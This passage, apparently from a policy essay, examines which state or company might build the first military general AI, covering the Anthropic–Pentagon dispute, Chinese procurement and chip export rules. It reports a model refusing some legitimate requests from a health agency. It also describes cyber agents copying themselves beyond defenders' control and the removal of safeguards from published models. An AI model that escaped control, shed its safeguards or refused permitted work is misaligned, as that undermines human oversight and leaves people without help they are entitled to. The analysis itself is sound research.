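People stayed in charge throughout the ship incident, even if they were badly informed. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about software that armed forces would send out to plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself. They think AI-safety researchers have tied loss of control too closely to superintelligence, while ethicists of war have concentrated on robots that shoot. They compare a robot that goes wrong to an industrial accident, because it eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither and might copy itself, and defenders could not be sure they had found every copy.

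Dubber and Lazar expect states to want these agents despite the risk. Many governments already threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water, because the prospect of civilian suffering is powerful pressure. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack cut off its leaders. Rivalry would push states to use such agents before testing them properly. In the formula V − wH, harm to civilians would become part of the military value, V, as well as a cost that the system might ignore.

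This would be a catastrophe on a smaller scale than extinction. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe so that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami falls near the lower end. They answer the objection that autonomous software is too fragile to do so much damage by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that spread around the world in 2017 and cost more than $14 billion, though neither could adapt. The two outbreaks show that crude software can do great harm quickly. They are weaker evidence that an agent could survive for months while people hunted for it, because defenders brought both under control.

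In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought independent decision-making was its weakest part. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed make the threat more believable. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because inspectors would need to see the secret software flaws that each side planned to exploit, and a flaw loses its value once the other side knows about it. They want governments to keep the agents from spreading and to develop defences. They also want water and power systems to have manual controls and important records to be kept on paper. Manual controls and paper records would also help against ordinary hackers, so they are worth having even if the agents never appear.

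### From many tools to one headquarters

People who fear a military general AI can accept all this and reply that an army would come to have one through ordinary use. It might start with separate tools for intelligence, targeting, supplies and budgets. Passing results between them by hand is slow, so the army would connect them, and then want another program to coordinate them. The cyber agent that Dubber and Lazar describe has this structure, with one program directing several specialised ones. If a rival seemed to be moving faster, each step would look like a modest improvement, and nobody would have to propose building a general AI for war.

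Officers who no longer planned supply routes or compared intelligence reports would also lose the ability to do so, and the next generation might never learn. Dubber and Lazar mention Jan Kulveit and colleagues' theory of "gradual disempowerment", in which small advances in AI steadily reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and government. In an army, this process would gradually produce something like Lem's headquarters. Officers could still legally overrule the system, but they would be less and less able to judge when they should.

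The reply is plausible, but connecting tools doesn't by itself make them generally intelligent. Officials told CNN that parts of the American government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards, which could just as easily lead to incompatible programs. Lindsay expects automation to create more work for people, who have to maintain the systems and decide what to ask of them. The coordinating program would probably be a company's general model, in which case the army would have adapted the first general AI rather than built it. An army could learn how dependent it had become on the software by holding a large exercise with it switched off.

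## American companies and the Pentagon as possible first builders

In 2009, Fish expected the first thinking machine to come from DARPA. This was reasonable, because the American armed forces had paid for much of the country's AI research for decades, and DARPA had already backed two of the field's most ambitious efforts.

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years in their book *Strategic Computing* (2002). The programme's managers chose a demonstration for each armed service: a vehicle that could drive itself across country for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force, and a system to help the Navy manage battles at sea. They hoped that better chips and better programs would combine into machine intelligence.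 Many of the parts improved, but they did not combine into anything like a thinking machine. By the end of the 1980s DARPA had moved much of the money to faster computers.

The other effort was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat's staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, hoping that a program with enough of it could reason about anything. DARPA became an important funder of Lenat's company, Cycorp. In May 2002 Stephen Reed of Cycorp described three DARPA projects to the SL4 mailing list, including one to find connections between terrorism suspects. Cycorp's first product searched for ways an enemy could break into a computer network, and a "strategic military facility" was already using it. Reed also hoped that Cyc would one day represent and direct its own behaviour, and so become a "Seed AI", an AI that can improve itself. At the time Cyc held more than a million facts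 but had no goals and could not modify its own code.

Cycorp is close to what Daugherty had predicted, since it had military money and a military customer and aimed to build a self-improving machine. It failed despite the Pentagon's support because typing in facts was a poor way to make a general AI.

### Counting the projects

In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which lists 45 projects in 30 countries. He found that nine had military ties and four had none, and he could not tell for the other 32. He counted any connection that appeared in public information as a tie, and most were research grants. A university group that took Navy money to study human memory therefore counted, even if the Navy never saw its code.

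McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Again, only a small minority had known military ties.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The share of projects with military ties in 2017 could have been anywhere from 20%, if none of the 32 unknown projects had any, to 91%, if all of them did. Secret projects would not appear in the surveys. The counts also give tiny groups the same weight as DeepMind, Google's large AI laboratory, which was far more likely to succeed.

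The definition of military ties has mattered even more since 2025, when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all signed Pentagon contracts. All four have military ties by Baum's standard, but none is a military project, because the armed forces don't run the companies and did not commission their main models.

### Money, chips and staff

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres and chips for AI. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, much of it for drones and other vehicles. Its 2025 contracts with the four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. Their maximum total of $800 million equals about half a day of the four technology giants' planned investment.

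The Pentagon could afford more, since its budget is around a trillion dollars a year. Getting the chips and the people would be harder. El Capitan, the government supercomputer in California that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AI-capable processors. xAI had installed about 200,000 in Memphis by early 2025, and companies have built larger sites since. The government can make manufacturers fill its orders first, but that would take chips from the American companies that are already ahead.

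Federal pay makes it hard for the Pentagon to hire AI researchers. Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The Army responded that June by making four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product. They could advise the Army but not train a frontier model for it, which would take a much larger, full-time staff.

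A secret laboratory might still exist, but the government's behavior is the best evidence that none is ahead of the companies. When Anthropic finished Mythos, an unusually capable model, in the spring of 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly began using it within weeks. The NSA is the agency most likely to have a secret rival model. It might use Mythos for some jobs and a better model of its own for others, but the simpler explanation is that it had nothing as good. President Trump's executive order that June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also attributes the American lead to the "enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry".

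### How the companies became suppliers

Some of the companies used to refuse this work. In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video. Google removed that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

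OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, describes an "intimate relationship" between the four companies and the military. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI.

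Much of what people do on such a site is office work, and a general model that drafts memos for the Army is the same kind of product as one that drafts them for a bank. The contracts make the armed forces a customer with special requirements, but they don't by themselves make the product weapons-oriented.

The government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", can make a system sound more capable than it is. A Pentagon announcement that uses the term may now concern routine software, such as a program that sorts invoices. Trump complained at an AI summit in 2025 that he could not stand the word "artificial", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

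The Autonomous Warfare Command is a planned headquarters that would bring the Pentagon's separate drone efforts together. Officials want it to start operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's December 2026 article *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It would make the armed forces a stronger customer for AI that controls weapons, but the plan does not make it a laboratory for general AI.

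### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers fought openly over who decides how the armed forces may use a general model. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed these agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

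In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so allowing all lawful uses would be too permissive.

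The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it was a bad offer, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

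The two restrictions had little force in practice, because Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The Pentagon said it had no plans to do what the restrictions prohibited, but it refused to promise that it wouldn't. Anthropic insisted on that promise even though it could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping it. Both sides thought the principle was very important, because models will become more capable and the Pentagon's plans may change.

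### What the government did

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military equipment. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

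Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a comment on the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

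Michael's memo justifying the designation also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connect the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question had made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

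### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Lin's case concerned a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. She set aside the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

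The other law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

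The judges also viewed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because an installed copy stays as it was, but a military that wants to keep up must replace it regularly, and each replacement depends on the company's training choices.

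The same is true of every other supplier, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Judge Neomi Rao also used the phrase "black box" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The ruling could also discourage the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues want. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse an order that the Pentagon's lawyers think is lawful, and its maker might then appear to have manipulated the product to make it fail.

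### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own. The second limit applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so this limit gives less protection than Anthropic's did, at least on paper. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety software in place and involve cleared staff. Amodei told his employees that the promised safeguards were "safety theater". He had a competitor's interest in saying so, since his company had just lost the business, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about the safeguards.

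xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording for classified systems. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified work by October, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported.

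One company's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon roughly seven months of trouble but did not stop it from using general models. If all the frontier labs had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to compel them, buy weaker models or build its own. Officials wanted frontier models badly enough to threaten a supplier, but they turned to other companies instead of starting a laboratory.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026)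 thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, both the label under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other measures remain in effect.

The two sides kept some ties during the dispute. In April Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, and Anthropic gave government partners access to the model for cyber defence. Security agencies were therefore using one of the most capable models in the world while most of the public could not. If a company builds the first undisputed general AI, security agencies could again have access that most of the public lacks, and they could start using the system almost as soon as it is built.

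### Contracts and classified versions

A contract is the easiest of several ways for a state to get a company's model for military use. American agencies have obtained every leading model this way. A contract mainly changes who uses the model and for what, so the model's character stays much as the company made it. Good training by the company therefore gives some protection against an AI that cares about nobody, but little against a ruthless commander.

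In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. Refusals that make sense for the public can get in the way of people who study dangerous diseases for a living, and of soldiers. Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, came with a looser usage policy and a monitoring system that recorded risk scores but could not intervene or report them to Anthropic.

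Vincent's September report mentions early use of "military-tuned" frontier models across the Pentagon. The phrase could mean anything from teaching a model military abbreviations to removing its reluctance to help kill people. The difference matters greatly for the question of general disregard, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the tuning involves.

An army can fine-tune a model itself if the developer publishes the weights. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024. That month Scale AI, which prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version fine-tuned for military planning and intelligence work. An army can use such a model without further help from the original developer, which cannot take it back. But the most capable American models are not available for download, so an army that relies on published weights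 gets an older or weaker system.

### Compulsion and nationalisation

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that officials had considered forcing a company to cooperate. The act clearly lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it is less clear that he could use it to make a company supply a product it doesn't sell, and a Claude without the two restrictions might count as one. No court has decided this question, because Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead. A company could easily obey an order to cancel a clause in its terms of use, but training a model to fight without supervision would take months of skilled work from engineers who could resign, or who might do the job badly without anyone noticing.

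The label puts pressure on AI companies. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in, and the other labs have seen what a refusal can cost. Trump also signed a memorandum in June 2026 that, according to the White House, directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This is a reasonable precaution against a supplier switching off a model in the middle of a battle. But it could also delay a safety repair if a company found its model behaving dangerously and officials were slow to approve the change.

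Nationalisation would give the state the most control, because officials could direct the training of the next model from the beginning. If companies would otherwise build the first general AI, it is the only one of these methods that could make that AI a military project. There are precedents for and against a seizure. In 1917 Woodrow Wilson took over the railways for the First World War, using a power that Congress had given him. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War without such a power, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore have a much stronger legal case if Congress first passed a law allowing it.

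The government can also buy influence without seizing a company. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. A similar stake in a frontier lab, together with large contracts and the threat of being labeled a supply-chain risk, would make it harder for the lab to refuse the government again, though the stake would not let officials choose what the lab's models learn.

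## China, Russia and other governments as possible first builders

Many American arguments for building general AI quickly depend on what China will do. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears in conversations about AI safety that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

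A rival state can build the first weapons-oriented general AI only if it can train a leading model and wants to use it to defeat an enemy. Evidence of the ability is often poor evidence of the intent, and vice versa. An army that orders a thousand chatbots clearly wants AI but may be unable to train a good model, and a country with excellent laboratories may want AI mainly for its factories.

### What the Chinese army buys

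In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state arms companies to make civilian goods as well, partly to make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced a broader policy, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. Military-civil fusion opens military procurement to civilian companies and universities, so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw on the technology of the whole economy.

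*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, so the old arms industry still leads. But of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and most of those were young companies.

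The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. An army can buy software, servers and drones at that price, but it can't commission a frontier model. The notices leave out classified contracts, so they don't rule out a large secret one.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and PLA units soon began naming DeepSeek in procurement requests. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these requests within about six months, on a site that posts around 25,000 procurement notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several requests. One unit wanted a system to translate documents and analyse flight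 paths, and another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a practice network for cyberattacks that could work with DeepSeek and similar models.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of Chinese AI. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises its findings on the People's Liberation Army, which has explored running models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks. People with links to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times, most recently in August, but what they discussed is not public.

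A unit may not have received what it requested. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish whether all the products in them had been built, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Cheung and Lau report that specialists at a PLA artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too big for small battlefield robots. A lighter DeepSeek model fitted better but reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

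These records mostly show an army adapting civilian models, much as the Pentagon does. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's commercial labs, not its government, are developing the country's most capable models.

### Whether Beijing is racing for general AI

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This was the first explicit reference to general AI in a major national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium takes the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing doubts that ever larger models are the only way to reach general AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the promise takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Most of the plan's other passages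 on AI concern its use in industry and public services.

The wording is also ambiguous. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that the Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence". The second could describe any AI with many uses, including an ordinary chatbot.

An earlier policy, the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, set a target for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the policy does not attribute the changes it predicts to AGI. Sheehan acknowledges that the policy could be a smokescreen for a secret programme, but it steers scarce money, chips and talent towards applications and so away from any such programme. Private investment in Chinese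 AI companies also fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while investors put around $100 billion into AI companies elsewhere in roughly the first eight months of 2025.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further and argues that the race between America and China began as a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his remark that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the race to AGI is mostly between American companies, some of which use the Chinese threat to argue for lighter regulation.

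The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. China's 2017 AI plan listed theories of general AI among its research goals. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. On this view, spreading AI through the economy pays for frontier research, so a government can pursue both.

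This shows that Chinese officials fund research into general AI, but not that they are racing to build it. Some of Jamestown's evidence also depends on the ambiguous term "general artificial intelligence". For example, it includes a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence" and instructions to put large models into factories. If the term only means general-purpose AI, these are ordinary industrial policy.

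The sceptics' case has weakened more for Chinese companies than for the Chinese government. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might improve so fast that it threatened human survival. People in China are taking very powerful AI seriously, but this warning doesn't show that the government plans to build it, let alone as a weapon. The clearest official call for a state race to AGI is still the American commission's request for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

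### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Chinese developers had made seven of the top 28 language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap despite a serious shortage of computing power. But American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so China is further behind the best existing systems than such rankings suggest.

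In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee wrote that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that in September 2026 an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is nearly six, so this is better evidence that the lead is short than that it has vanished.

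Despite having fewer chips, Chinese developers have kept up partly through distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, and used these to train an Alibaba model further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a US official who considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap with US models has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said advances in engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

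The dispute matters for predicting who will build general AI first. Copying a stronger model's answers helps a developer catch up but helps much less with overtaking, because the stronger model has to exist first. If the US official is right, China is better placed to build the second general AI than the first, but if the Chinese developers are right, they could take the lead once they had enough chips.

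PLA-linked researchers also use distillation widely, but mostly to make small models for specific tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), members of a military intelligence unit used OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could handle such code entirely inside military networks. The result is a useful specialised tool rather than a general AI.

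### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though since December 2025 it has been willing to license sales of one older model, the Nvidia H200. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau also requires a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries (BIS 2026). But a Chinese company could avoid these rules by renting chips, for instance in a Malaysian data centre.

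A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in any other country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

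990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That limit is low, since xAI's Memphis site already had more than 250 times as many processors in early 2025. Data centres that work as a single network count as one, so an operator can't escape the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.

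US chip curbs are likely to delay Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. American companies' defences against distillation had already slowed Zhipu, which had hoped to release a much larger model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until early 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

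These forecasts assume that the rule works. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes chip smuggling as large enough to undermine the existing controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

### Putin's remark and Russia's resources

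In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world. People who want America to hurry have quoted the remark ever since, usually leaving out his next point, that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Russia gives up nothing by promising to share while it is behind, but the rest of his remarks show that he thought AI enormously valuable.

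Russia has few of the resources needed to build general AI. Its main chip designers relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and no Russian factory can make comparable chips. When the internet company Yandex built the country's fastest supercomputer in 2021, it used about 1,600 Nvidia processors of the generation before the H100. Russia has also lost IT workers. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year and not returned.

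Russian companies can still train large models. The state-controlled bank Sber published one with about 700 billion parameters in November 2025. But another bank, T-Bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen, which is cheaper than training a good model from scratch. The armed forces also rely on foreign parts. Ukrainians who took apart Russian Lancet attack drones found small Nvidia computers in them. Russia is therefore far more likely to turn somebody else's model into a weapon than to train the first general AI.

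### Israel, Britain, France and the Gulf states

Israel's army already uses AI to suggest targets, and its signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. This work is the closest any of these countries has come to the secret military laboratory that Daugherty expected, though the model was a specialised tool. The army has depended on American companies for much of its other computing. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200 after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

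Britain has the researchers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns the laboratory and the computers it trains on. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has only 5,448 Nvidia processors, so a British government project would probably have to adapt an existing model rather than train its own.

France could make a competent military model without an American or Chinese developer. Mistral, a company in Paris, trains large models from scratch, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use them. But Mistral's models have trailed the leading ones, and the company uses American chips.

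The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could host a leading model much sooner than they could train one. Both have the money and energy for enormous data centres. In 2023 an Emirati state institute trained Falcon 180B, then a respectable model, on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors. Both countries need the US government's permission to import the best chips, and both have brought in American companies as partners.

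### Could a project stay hidden?

A secret project that used 100,000 H100 processors would need about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per processor including cooling and other equipment. That is enough power for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites could photograph the site's power lines and cooling plant, and chipmakers and smugglers would know that somebody had bought the processors.

It would be easier to hide what a data centre was doing than to hide the data centre itself. China has many large commercial ones, and satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are training a shopping assistant or a cyber weapon. A government that wanted secrecy could therefore order a company to do the work in its usual buildings with its usual staff.

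Missing experts can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a less useful clue now, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves. But competitors would still notice if dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs at once.

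The PLA chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick found are tiny by comparison. In May 2025 one military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s. Hundreds of other PLA requests for advanced American chips are public. This would be odd if the PLA had a large secret supply, although a secret programme might not share its chips with ordinary units.

### Stealing or downloading a model instead

Those sixteen chips might be enough to run a frontier model, though they are far too few to train one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they could just hold it. A state that stole the file could therefore skip training, the most expensive and conspicuous part of the work.

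If the first general AI were stolen, it would still be the victim's, and the thief would have a copy. The thief could quickly turn the copy into a weapon by removing its refusals and training it for war. But the copy would soon be out of date, and the thief might lack the staff and chips to improve it without stealing again. The November chip rule does nothing to prevent such theft, and it formally abolished an export classification for model weights that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

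Governments can use a published model without stealing it. The House committees say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's open model. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A small state could do the same, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, but Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced ones.

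### Ranking the candidates

This table ranks the governments separately by the AI they could train and by how much evidence there is that they want general AI for war. American companies lead them all in capability.

| Candidate | Capability | Intent |
|---|---|---|
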